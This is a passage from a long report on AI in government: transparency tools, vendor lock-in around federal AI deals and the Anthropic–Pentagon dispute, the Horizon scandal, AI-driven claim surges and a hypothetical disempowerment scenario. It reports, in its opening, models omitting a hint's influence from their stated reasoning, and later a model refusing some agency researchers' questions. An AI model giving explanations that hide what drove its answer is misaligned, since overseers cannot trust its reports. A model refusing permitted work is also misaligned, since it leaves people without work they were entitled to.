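Some experimental evidence supports Caputo's warning that a language model's explanation may have little to do with its answer. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Later models may do better, but an agency would have to test them, for instance by changing only the claimant's nationality in a file and checking whether the decision changed.

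### Reading the state with the same tools

Optimists about AI reply that it can also help citizens see what the state is doing. Governments publish far more documents than anyone can read, and journalists, auditors and legislators can use software to search them.

The news organisation CalMatters built a database of California's legislature that uses AI to help reporters search hearings, votes and donations. CalMatters analysed more than a million votes and found that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time on average. Many let a bill die by not voting, which made it harder for voters to hold them responsible. In Brazil, volunteers wrote a program called Rosie that checks the expense claims of members of congress and has flagged thousands as suspicious. Brazil's federal audit court has its own program, Alice, which scans government tender notices and alerts auditors to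 possible problems.

Simpler methods can be just as useful. Days before the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers in Los Angeles checked a federal list of 20,930 suspected noncitizen voters in California and couldn't find 42% of them in the state's current voter file. They also found at least 22 apparent citizens on the list, according to Salon's *Trump DOJ's California noncitizen voter list riddled with errors* (2026).

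Bello y Villarino suggests that AI could check officials' decisions as they make them, and alert the people affected when a decision departs from earlier practice. A refused claimant might then learn that most people with similar evidence had succeeded. This would help most where past practice was sound, since a system trained on decisions that were consistently too harsh would flag a fair one as unusual.

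### Who controls access

All of these projects needed records that a government had published or that a court had made it release. Lawyers had to sue to see internal ICE documents showing that the agency had taken in nearly 100 million voter records by late May 2026. The documents don't show whether any of those records reached ELITE, and Palantir denies that any did (Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery*). The state, by contrast, can usually require people to supply their data, and one agency can often get that data from another without asking the people concerned.

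AI increases the state's information advantage over citizens if officials can combine any records they hold while outsiders still have to request documents one at a time. A government could reduce this advantage by publishing test results and anonymised decisions in machine-readable form, but it would have to ensure that nobody could identify the claimants.

Estonia's Data Tracker gives citizens some direct control by letting them see which public bodies have looked up their records in participating databases. They can complain if they see no good reason for a search. Some police and security searches don't appear. A parent can learn, for example, that the Social Insurance Board checked her address, but the tracker doesn't show what the Board concluded from it.

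## Outsourcing government functions to AI companies

A government often cannot explain or test its software because only the company that supplied it has the means to do so. Some companies withhold their methods from courts and claimants as trade secrets, and even the agency that bought the software may know little more than the claimant does.

### Tools and functions

Buying software doesn't by itself give a company control over public decisions. If a benefits office uses a chatbot to draft letters and the supplier goes bankrupt, staff can write the letters themselves, only more slowly. But if the supplier's agent collects the evidence, applies the eligibility test and starts the payments, and the office has let its caseworkers go, the office has handed over a function, even if the contract calls it a software licence. If that supplier goes bankrupt, nobody at the office can decide a claim.

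To stay in charge of a function, a government has to keep:

- its data, including past decisions and the reasons for them, in a format that another system can read
- the ability to test the system on cases of its own choosing, and to have it changed
- staff who know the work well enough to notice a bad result
- a replacement that could take over before the public suffered much, whether a rival product, an in-house system or people

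Supporters of outsourcing can reply that many agencies already lack most of these. No benefits agency could train a model as good as the leading commercial ones, and a supplier with hundreds of customers finds faults that a single agency might take years to encounter. Anthropic tested its model Claude with 34 developers in Utah's state agencies, and 71% reported saving at least 20 hours in four weeks, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026). The company's figures are unverified and based on the developers' own estimates.

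Estonia used private companies' skills without handing them a government function. Firms built much of the system through which the country's registers exchange data, but the state kept control of it and published the code.

### How a low price leads to a costly exit

Vendor dependence means that a government cannot change, inspect or replace a system without the company that supplies it. It usually builds slowly. The supplier offers the first year for almost nothing. Staff develop templates and habits around the product, and managers redesign procedures to suit it. When experienced people leave, the agency doesn't replace them, because the software covers their work. By the end of the contract, switching suppliers means moving the records, retraining everyone and running two systems at once for a while.

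Suppose a rival would do the same work for £2 million a year, but switching costs £10 million. Leaving would then cost the agency £20 million over a five-year contract, so the current supplier can charge almost £4 million a year and the agency still saves money by staying. The cost of switching also weakens the agency in other disputes with the supplier, such as whether it can see test results.

### ChatGPT and Claude for a dollar

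In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for American federal agencies, began announcing AI deals under its OneGov programme. GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would offer ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for $1 a few days later, and Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents an agency.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, warned the following March that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that she was less worried about technical obstacles to switching than about habit, since most people stay with a product because changing is a nuisance.

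The first deals ended that autumn. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated in late November 2026, gives the new terms:

| | First offer | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 (accounts differ on whether per agency or per user) | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

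Anthropic had first extended its $1 offer by a month, to the end of October, according to *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026). Neither of the new deals requires a minimum purchase, and both also cover state and local governments.

Under usage pricing, an agency pays for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports analysts' warnings that such costs are hard to predict. For example, if a model summarises 400,000 claims a year, using 50,000 tokens on each at $5 per million tokens, the annual bill is $100,000, or $50,000 with a 50% discount. If the agency then switches to an agent that rereads each file many times and uses 2 million tokens per claim, the discounted bill rises to $2 million. The vendor could also offset the discount by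 raising the undiscounted price, unless the contract fixes it.

GSA (2026) attributes savings of about $1.4 billion to the AI agreements, which gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to the tools. That is about $400 per employee, but agencies saved this amount only if they would otherwise have paid that much more.

The renewals don't show that agencies were unable to switch suppliers, since they still had several to choose from and any introductory offer ends with a higher price. The Department of Health and Human Services plans to buy Claude without inviting competing bids, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The department may have found Claude the best product for the work, or it may already have arranged the work around Claude.

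In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, which unintentionally provided a better test of dependence. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had six months to stop. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that a month after the order, the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran because the model was "deeply embedded" in its systems. Removing the model from military operations was much harder than removing it from civilian offices. Office staff could apparently do without a chatbot at short notice, though nobody measured how much their work suffered.

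### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Trump's order followed months of argument over what the Department of Defense could do with Claude. Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

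Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with information about Americans. The department held that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, a senior department official, said Anthropic had suggested in a meeting that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

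On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential. Anthropic refused. Trump issued his order, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

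Two federal courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The law she considered covers sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't require hostile intent because the law behind the designation refers to "any person". The majority concluded that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's account of the government's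 motives.

The judges also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that once the military has deployed a model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see how it is used. The majority thought the risk could come earlier, from training that made Claude refuse certain tasks. These views are compatible. The department tests each new model before using it, which should reveal consistent refusals but might miss rare ones. The evidence before the appeals court included Claude's refusal to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given little weight to what seems to be the same episode, because that agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

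In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) writes that the full court will probably agree to rehear it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, and civilian agencies can buy it at a 40% discount.

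### Two opposed worries

One worry is that a company will limit what an elected government can do. Voters can't remove Anthropic's directors, and if a government had no replacement for a system, the supplier's terms of use would in effect become law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. But the department had accepted the two limits earlier, and Hegseth himself said it had many other suppliers. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms. Refusals that a model learns in training are therefore the more serious form of this worry.

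The other worry is that a government will punish companies for setting limits. If software replaces the officials who might refuse an order, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few remaining checks, though it is no more democratic than an official's. But if a company can lose its business with every military contractor over one refusal, other companies are less likely to refuse anything or to criticise the government in public. Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing.

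Congress could reduce both worries by deciding for itself when the military may use AI to kill people or monitor Americans. Its rules would bind the department whichever supplier it used, and voters could hold legislators responsible for them.

### Horizon

The British Post Office, a state-owned company, has depended on one supplier for more than 25 years. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a subsidiary of the Japanese company Fujitsu. Horizon was conventional software. Its errors made money appear to be missing from branches, and the sub-postmasters who ran them had to make up the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people of crimes such as theft and false accounting, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

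Paul Patterson, the head of Fujitsu's European business, admitted in January 2024 that the company had known about bugs almost from the start. Its staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, although the Post Office denied this for years.

The Post Office could check little by itself because it depended on Fujitsu for detailed transaction records and for expert witnesses to explain them in court. Its contract also limited how many records it could request without paying more. But it knew enough to have stopped prosecuting. In 2010 its staff discussed with Fujitsu a bug that had affected about 60 branches, and the meeting notes included a warning that publicity could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of.

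English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and sub-postmasters couldn't get the records that would have provided that evidence. *Computer Weekly* published seven of their stories in 2009. A group of 555 sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could have caused the shortfalls in their accounts. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024, months after a television drama made the scandal a national issue. By then some sub-postmasters had died, and the public inquiry later heard that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

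Even then, the Post Office could not easily stop using Horizon. Attempts to replace the system had failed or run late, and in 2025 the Post Office was still extending Fujitsu's contract.

### When the model changes but the law doesn't

Horizon's errors at least stayed in the code until someone edited it, whereas a language model's behaviour can change whenever its supplier replaces it with a new version.

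Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, released three months apart, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In their first test, the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 98% to 2%. Critics pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The older version had nearly always answered yes and the newer one nearly always answered no, so neither was really working out whether a number was prime. The model may have been no less capable than before, but a similar switch from yes to no in a system that assessed benefit claims would have led it to reject nearly all of them, including valid ones.

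The military's arrangement offers some protection because a deployed Claude model stays fixed and the department evaluates its successor before switching. The 2025 deal for civilian agencies promised "continuous updates as new capabilities are released", according to MeriTalk. Such updates benefit someone drafting emails, but an agency deciding claims would need to control when each one took effect.

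An agency could keep a set of old cases and run every new version of the model on them. Suppose a new version changes 100 of 2,000 test decisions, turning 60 awards into refusals and 40 refusals into awards. The approval rate falls by only one percentage point, which might look like ordinary variation, but one claimant in 20 would get a different answer. In a system that decides 400,000 claims a year, that would be 20,000 people. Officials would have to read the 100 cases to see whether the new answers were better.

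An agency can also ask to stay on one version of a model, but suppliers eventually retire old models, and an old version may have security flaws that a newer one lacks.

### Contract clauses, open models and public computing

Contracts are the most common safeguard. White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to seek terms that let them move their data and models to another supplier, and the EU has published voluntary model clauses for buying AI. There is little evidence yet that either has made suppliers easier to replace. The Post Office had some contractual rights to Horizon's records, but it didn't use them to find out whether the people it prosecuted were innocent. Legislation can reduce some of the cost of changing suppliers. From January 2027, EU law will stop cloud companies from charging customers to switch, although agencies will still have to pay to retrain their staff.

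A government has more control over an open model, because it can download a copy that the developer can't alter or withdraw. Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus in 2025, with details of how they had trained it. But open models tend to be less capable than the best commercial ones, and a government needs staff to run them. Governments have had mixed experience with open-source office software. Munich spent about a decade moving some 15,000 computers to Linux, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had moved most of its offices away from Microsoft's products by late 2025 and expected to save money within about a year.

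Public computing centres, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, could run such models without a commercial cloud company. So far they mainly serve researchers, and most depend on chips from one company, Nvidia.

GSA's USAi platform lets agencies compare models from several companies. This should make it easier to leave a supplier whose prices rise or whose model gets worse, but it also makes it easier to exclude one for political reasons. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the platform immediately, six months before Lin ruled that the order was unlawful retaliation.

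## Citizens who use AI to claim, appeal and object

Citizens, like governments, can use commercial language models. Someone who has lost a benefit can show the refusal letter to a free chatbot and have a draft appeal within minutes. If forms, deadlines and legal language keep people from money the law entitles them to, this kind of help should make it easier to get, and agencies would hear from people who used to give up.

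AI could reduce all three kinds of administrative burden. For the woman with arthritis, a chatbot could cut the learning costs by explaining the PIP test and telling her to ask for reconsideration before she appeals. It could cut the compliance costs by drafting her letter, and a more capable agent could also collect her medical reports, fill in the form and track the deadline. An agent that remembered her case could lower the psychological costs by sparing her from explaining it to each new official.

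The law professor David Engstrom sees "massive access-widening potential" in AI for American civil courts, where many people facing eviction or debt claims never turn up and lose by default (Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts*). Justice Adam Hatcher, who heads Australia's Fair Work Commission, tested ChatGPT on an unfair dismissal claim. It prepared an application and a witness statement in under ten minutes but made up parts of the story, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. Hatcher still thinks AI improves access to justice, because a dismissed worker can quickly learn that the commission exists and that the deadline is 21 days.

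### Eighty-four surges

More people ask for something when asking becomes easier. After Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) look for similar effects from AI. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

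They first had a language model list 2,288 services in 12 countries that might be affected. A service stayed in the dataset only if AI could plausibly make it easier to use, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Language models did most of the searching, and a person checked every remaining case. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

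Officials attributed the surge to AI in 58 of the 84 cases. In 87% of cases, the cause was easily produced text, which people had a model write and then submitted themselves. Requests became more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Most users seem to have acted in good faith, but some in Brazil submitted AI-generated medical certificates to get disability benefit, and organised groups in the United States challenged voters' registrations in bulk.

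Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't show that AI caused these surges or how common such surges are. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some of those figures were rising before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues still think AI is a likely cause, because otherwise officials in many countries would have had to make the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the officials agree partly as a result of how cases were selected: a case qualified only if somebody had blamed AI. Officials may also have picked up the explanation from one another.

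The large share of cases involving text may reflect what officials can notice. They will probably suspect a chatbot if a 40-page letter cites rulings that don't exist, but a form that an AI agent has filled in correctly looks like any other form.

### German social courts

Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits and health insurance, mostly without charging claimants or requiring a lawyer. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in cases in 2025 that some of these courts attribute largely to AI. The national increases were smaller, at 10% for ordinary suits, to more than 263,500, and 47% for urgent applications, to almost 40,000 (WNOZ's *KI erleichtert Rechtsweg und erhöht Zahl der Sozialklagen*). An urgent application asks a judge for a temporary order, for instance to restore payments until the court decides the main case.

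Urgent applications kept rising in 2026. Social courts in Lower Saxony received 3,083 in the first half of the year, up from 1,495 a year earlier, while ordinary suits rose by 21%, according to Haufe's *Künstliche Intelligenz treibt Klagezahlen an Sozialgerichten in die Höhe* (2026). Lioba Huss, vice-president of the higher social court there, attributes the increase mainly to AI, which in her experience often recommends going to court. Judges have to deal with urgent applications first, so people with ordinary cases wait longer.

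The filings have also become longer. Bindra reports in *Klagen mit KI-Hilfe* that a complaint that needs only a few pages may now run to more than 100. A court president in Potsdam described one of 800 pages, and *Bürgergeld-Klagewelle durch KI* mentions an application of 4,500 pages. Judges have to examine all of it. According to Huss, much of the text is general law, with little about the claimant's own situation, on which a benefit calculation usually depends.

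AI is probably not the only cause. Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen (2026) attributes a rise of almost 20% in that state's cases in 2025 to the weak economy and the cost of living, and expects welfare reforms to bring more cases. A judge in Berlin-Brandenburg also mentions tougher sanctions on unemployed people. But the main reform of unemployment support took effect only in July 2026, so it can hardly explain why urgent applications had already doubled in Lower Saxony.

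Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) notes that people rarely label such filings, so judges estimate the number from experience. The federal government told the Bundestag that it had no concrete evidence of a recent increase.

The strain on the courts is real but uneven. Pending cases fell from more than 445,000 in 2017 to 325,000 in 2024, according to UA.News' *Germany’s social courts see surge in filings, some linked to AI* (2026), which relays a Deutsche Welle report. In Duisburg, urgent applications jumped in 2025, but the average case length fell from 14.8 months to 13.65 (Sozialgericht Duisburg, *Pressebericht 2025*, 2026).

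Claimants also have few alternatives to a chatbot. The members of parliament who questioned the government cited figures of 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law.

### Requests for information

The Australian government has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of requests written by AI. An official audit suggests that the system had other problems. In a sample of requests that were active in 2024, three departments had released documents in only 43% of cases and couldn't show that they had taken reasonable steps to help applicants (IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test*). If departments helped people ask for the right documents, they might receive fewer confused requests, whether written by people or by AI.

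Australian agencies can already refuse a freedom of information request that would take an unreasonable amount of work. In 2026 the Information Commissioner accepted one department's estimate that a request covering 143 documents would take 113.75 hours to process (Mondaq's *When Is An FOI Processing Estimate Reasonable?*). This power lets the government limit very large requests without charging everyone a fee, but it is less useful against thousands of small ones.

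Officials have told Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that freedom of information requests written with AI tend to be longer, broader and harder to understand. The regulator has responded with guidance reminding them that such requests are generally valid and that they must answer them (ICO, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a poll for the ICO, about 12% of people said they had made a request because AI suggested it (Miller, *Freedom of Information in the news*, 2026). However, an ICO director told MPs he couldn't say definitively that AI had caused the large rise in complaints to the regulator.

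### Americans without lawyers

The best figures come from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyses more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, at least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of cases. By the 2025 financial year the share had reached 16.8%, and the number of such cases had risen from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. The number of cases in which both sides had lawyers did not decline.

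These cases also create more work for the courts. By spring 2025, the number of filings, orders and other entries from their first 180 days had risen 158% per court from the pre-AI average. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed an AI-written case with 50 additional filings, all of which the court had to read and record. He calls the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts" (The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*).

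Shah and Levy also ran AI-detection software on 1,600 complaints. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. They don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, because everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no comparison group.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind on payments get sued and can't afford lawyers. The Trump administration has also cut back the federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. The critique adds that AI detectors are unreliable and more likely to flag writing by non-native English speakers.

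Debt doesn't explain the figures well. It should produce more defendants without lawyers, but their number fell slightly, while the number of plaintiffs without lawyers roughly doubled. The retreat of federal agencies better explains part of the jump in 2025, since people may have begun to bring cases that the government would once have brought for them. But the share had already risen to 14.5% in the 2024 financial year, before Trump returned to office. AI therefore probably contributed a good deal, though nobody can say how much.

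### Whether AI helps people win

There is no good evidence yet that claimants who use AI win more often. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored complaints written without a lawyer or a standard court form for features common in AI-generated text. The flagged complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones. Among cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4% of the flagged cases and 8.4% of the unflagged ones, but the flagged group had only 47 cases, so the difference means little.

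This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the other complaints, and some of these people may have had weak cases that they would not have filed without help. The score also picks out text that still looks like a chatbot's, so someone who used AI carefully and rewrote the draft could easily end up in the comparison group. A fair test would give AI help to a random half of people with similar claims and compare the results.

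The number of people who win can rise even if the success rate falls. In Saxony, claimants won at least partly in 24.4% of the urgent cases that judges decided in 2025, down from 26.1% the year before (Medienservice Sachsen). Suppose the number of decisions doubled from 100 to 200 while the success rate fell from 26% to 24%. The number of people who won would rise from 26 to 48, but the number who lost would also rise, from 74 to 152, and everyone else would wait longer.

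The American figures may not apply to benefit claims. The share of Social Security plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.3 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, according to Cohen-Sasson. These plaintiffs have to find a legal error in an existing decision, which may be harder to do with a chatbot than describing what went wrong.

### Fees, forms and more AI

Governments had responded explicitly in just over half of the 84 cases. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, obstacles such as fees or limits in 14, and small redesigns in 13, such as a Korean service that checks whether a case number is genuine. Schmitz and colleagues expect obstacles to become the usual response if surges get worse, because an agency can introduce them quickly. A fee needs little more than a payment system and a rule, whereas rebuilding a service can take years and often needs legislation.

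In Germany, Hesse's justice minister and the president of North Rhine-Westphalia's higher social court have suggested charging €15 for an urgent application. In November 2026 the state justice ministers called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, and a "protective fee" is one possibility (taz, 2026).

A €15 fee deters people more the poorer they are, however strong their case. Someone with a job would hardly notice it, but a person whose benefit has stopped and who has €20 left may be unable to pay, despite having one of the strongest reasons to apply urgently. The fee also does nothing to shorten an 800-page filing. Other obstacles exclude different people. Compulsory appointments, for example, are hard on disabled claimants, and identity checks are hard on people who struggle with computers.

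VdK, a German association that represents many benefit claimants, opposes fees and proposes page limits and online forms with clear questions. NRV (2026), an association of judges, wants assisted digital filing. Saxony's justice minister is considering a low fee and clearer rules on how to structure a filing, but rejects page limits (*KI-Klagen überlasten Gerichte*). Online forms seem the most promising of these ideas. A question such as "When did your payments stop, and what have you lived on since?" would get the facts that chatbots tend to leave out, and would also help people who don't use AI.

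If AI helped nearly everyone to claim the benefits they were due, governments might cut them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its spending forecasts on how many people have claimed in the past. If many more claimed, ministers would have to spend more or reduce the benefit. Reducing it would at least require an open political decision, unlike saving money through forms so difficult that some people don't claim.

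AI also makes surges in public comments harder to interpret. A thousand individually written objections to a planning proposal used to be decent evidence that many people cared. Now one person can produce them in an afternoon, or they may come from a thousand people who could not have written them without AI, and officials can't tell which from the text. During a consultation on Japan's energy plan, the authorities blocked some submissions by internet address. An identity check would show how many people were behind the comments, but it might deter those who are afraid to criticise the government under their own names.

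### When no person reads either side

Courts and agencies are beginning to use AI to read AI-written submissions. Baden-Württemberg is developing an AI assistant that will organise and summarise filings for judges, and selected social courts are due to test it in 2027. The law still requires a human to decide court cases, but it does not require this in many routine cases handled by other officials.

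A woman with arthritis could tell her AI agent in two sentences that on bad days she can't hold a cup. The agent would write a 30-page appeal. The agency's model would reduce the appeal to two sentences, apply the eligibility test and write a ten-page refusal. Her agent would then summarise the refusal and start the next appeal. Nobody would have read the appeal or the refusal, and a short form would have worked as well.

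If every decision reached in this way were correct, she would get her money sooner and avoid some unpleasant telephone calls, and many claimants would probably be happy with that. But research cited by Cohen-Sasson suggests that people also value being heard, even when they lose, and they may feel differently if they know that no person was listening. Officials would lose another chance to notice a bad rule, and an explanation does little for accountability if no person reads it. It would also be hard to know whether the decisions were correct if nobody read the cases.

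The agency would usually have a better AI agent than the claimant. It holds the past decisions, can test its system on them and can see which arguments succeeded in thousands of appeals. A claimant has her own papers and perhaps a free chatbot, while the most capable agents cost money. Among plaintiffs without lawyers in American federal courts, the share whose fees were waived because they were poor fell from 42.3% to 35.9% as filings surged, so the new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly the poorest. Companies can automate their claims too, and Georgetown Law points to evidence that debt collectors already do.

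A charity could narrow the gap if agencies gave it anonymised decisions to learn from. Commercial claims firms could do the same, but they would take a share of the money. Even a very good agent might not help if it ran on the same model as the agency's system. If the model misapplied the rule about bad days, the agency would wrongly refuse her claim, and her own agent would advise her not to appeal.

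## How a democracy could keep its elections and lose their effect

An AI agent might win a woman's appeal but leave the rule that wronged her in force for everyone else. If that happened across a whole government, elections could continue as normal but have less and less effect. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder form of this "relative disempowerment", in which the state may serve people well but they have little say in what it does.

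### A scenario from 2028 to 2045

Kulveit and colleagues describe this outcome without dates. The scenario below shows one way it could happen in an imaginary parliamentary democracy. Its dates show the order of events and are not a forecast.

In 2028 the benefits agency introduces a system that decides most claims within a week. It makes fewer mistakes than caseworkers did, and most claimants like it. Kulveit and colleagues expect gains of this kind, along with less crime and less petty corruption. The scenario requires the improvement to be real, because thousands of false debts would bring lawsuits and bad publicity, and a failed pilot could end the project, as one did in Amsterdam.

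By 2031 half the caseworkers have left and the agency hasn't replaced them. Those who remain handle exceptions, and few have ever decided an ordinary claim. This scenario assumes nobody will pay for spare staff who could do the work by hand. A long breakdown or a dispute with the supplier would expose the lack of such staff, and parliament might then make the agency rehire.

In this scenario, by 2034 ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law allows. Ministers still make the decisions, but they choose among options that the systems have drafted and costed. This would matter much less if the opposition, parliament's researchers and charities could produce good alternatives. The scenario assumes they can't, because they use similar models or can't get the government's data. A minister who rejected the advice, kept an election promise and turned out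 to be right could break the habit of relying on the systems.

By 2037, complaints get excellent answers. The woman with arthritis learns within an hour why her claim failed, and when she objects, the agency pays her. But it keeps its rule about bad days, so the next person with arthritis gets the same refusal. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe government as a loop in which institutions take in what citizens want, process it and report back. They argue that AI can disconnect these stages even if each model behaves as intended. The scenario assumes here that nobody with the power to change the rule looks for a pattern in the corrected cases. A court ruling that bound the agency in all similar cases would stop the repeated refusals.

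By 2042, taxes on AI profits bring in more than taxes on wages. This stage assumes that AI has replaced much paid work, that the government can tax AI's owners, and that politicians care less about people who pay less tax. Oil states provide only mixed evidence for the last assumption. If AI couldn't do some essential work, or if its profits went abroad, the government would still depend on workers.

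In 2045 the opposition wins an election after promising more generous disability benefits. The department's automated system estimates that the change would cost four times what the party told voters. Nobody left in the department can check the estimate, so the cabinet postpones the change, and four years later the share of claims approved has barely moved.

Even then, a determined minister could hire outside experts, test the estimate and pay for the change. The scenario therefore depends on several governments in a row deciding that this isn't worth the trouble. That is probably its least plausible assumption, since a party that delivered what voters wanted should have an advantage over its rivals. The assumption is more plausible if voters can't tell whether the estimate was honest.

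The earlier stages can happen without the shift in revenue. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that the failures they describe don't require AI to automate human work completely, and they think some have already begun.

### Six links

A toy calculation shows how voters' influence could fade without any single institution collapsing. Suppose a correction to a bad rule has to pass through six links:

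1. The people affected realise that the rule is at fault.
2. A party or newspaper takes up their complaint.
3. The election result reflects it.
4. The new government decides to act.
5. The agency changes the software as instructed.
6. The change reaches the people who needed it.

If the links are independent and each transmits the correction with probability *p*, the whole chain transmits it with probability *p*⁶. At 90% per link, 53% of corrections get through. At 70%, each link still works most of the time, but only 12% of corrections get through, so voters have lost more than three quarters of their influence.

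Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the toy model leaves out a lot. Courts offer a second route, which would raise the total to 22% if it were independent and also had a 12% chance. People can also try again, and five independent attempts at 12% each would have a 47% chance of at least one success. Automation might also strengthen some links. If software carried out every instruction exactly, the fifth link would rise from 70% to 100% and the total from 12% to 17%.

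On the other hand, links and routes may fail together. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that in the past, citizens who lost one kind of power could often fall back on another, such as the threat of unrest when the rich had captured politics. They fear that AI could weaken several kinds at once. The toy model also counts every blocked correction as a loss, although a court should sometimes block what a majority wants.

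### Erosion by lawful steps

Some democracies have already decayed through a series of lawful steps. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) finds that coups and blatant election-day fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement" has become more common. This is when an elected leader weakens the checks on his power one by one, using votes, referendums and decrees. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum approved about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 constitutional court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the judiciary, and over 3,000 judges lost their posts within six months.

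Bermeo thinks resistance to such changes is often fragmented because they seem too technical to draw street protests and no single event triggers one. Haggard and Kaufman (2021) also conclude, from 16 cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, that small steps divide and disorient the opposition. A contract for benefits software is no more interesting to most people than a change to electoral law, so a government could probably automate a great deal before many people objected.

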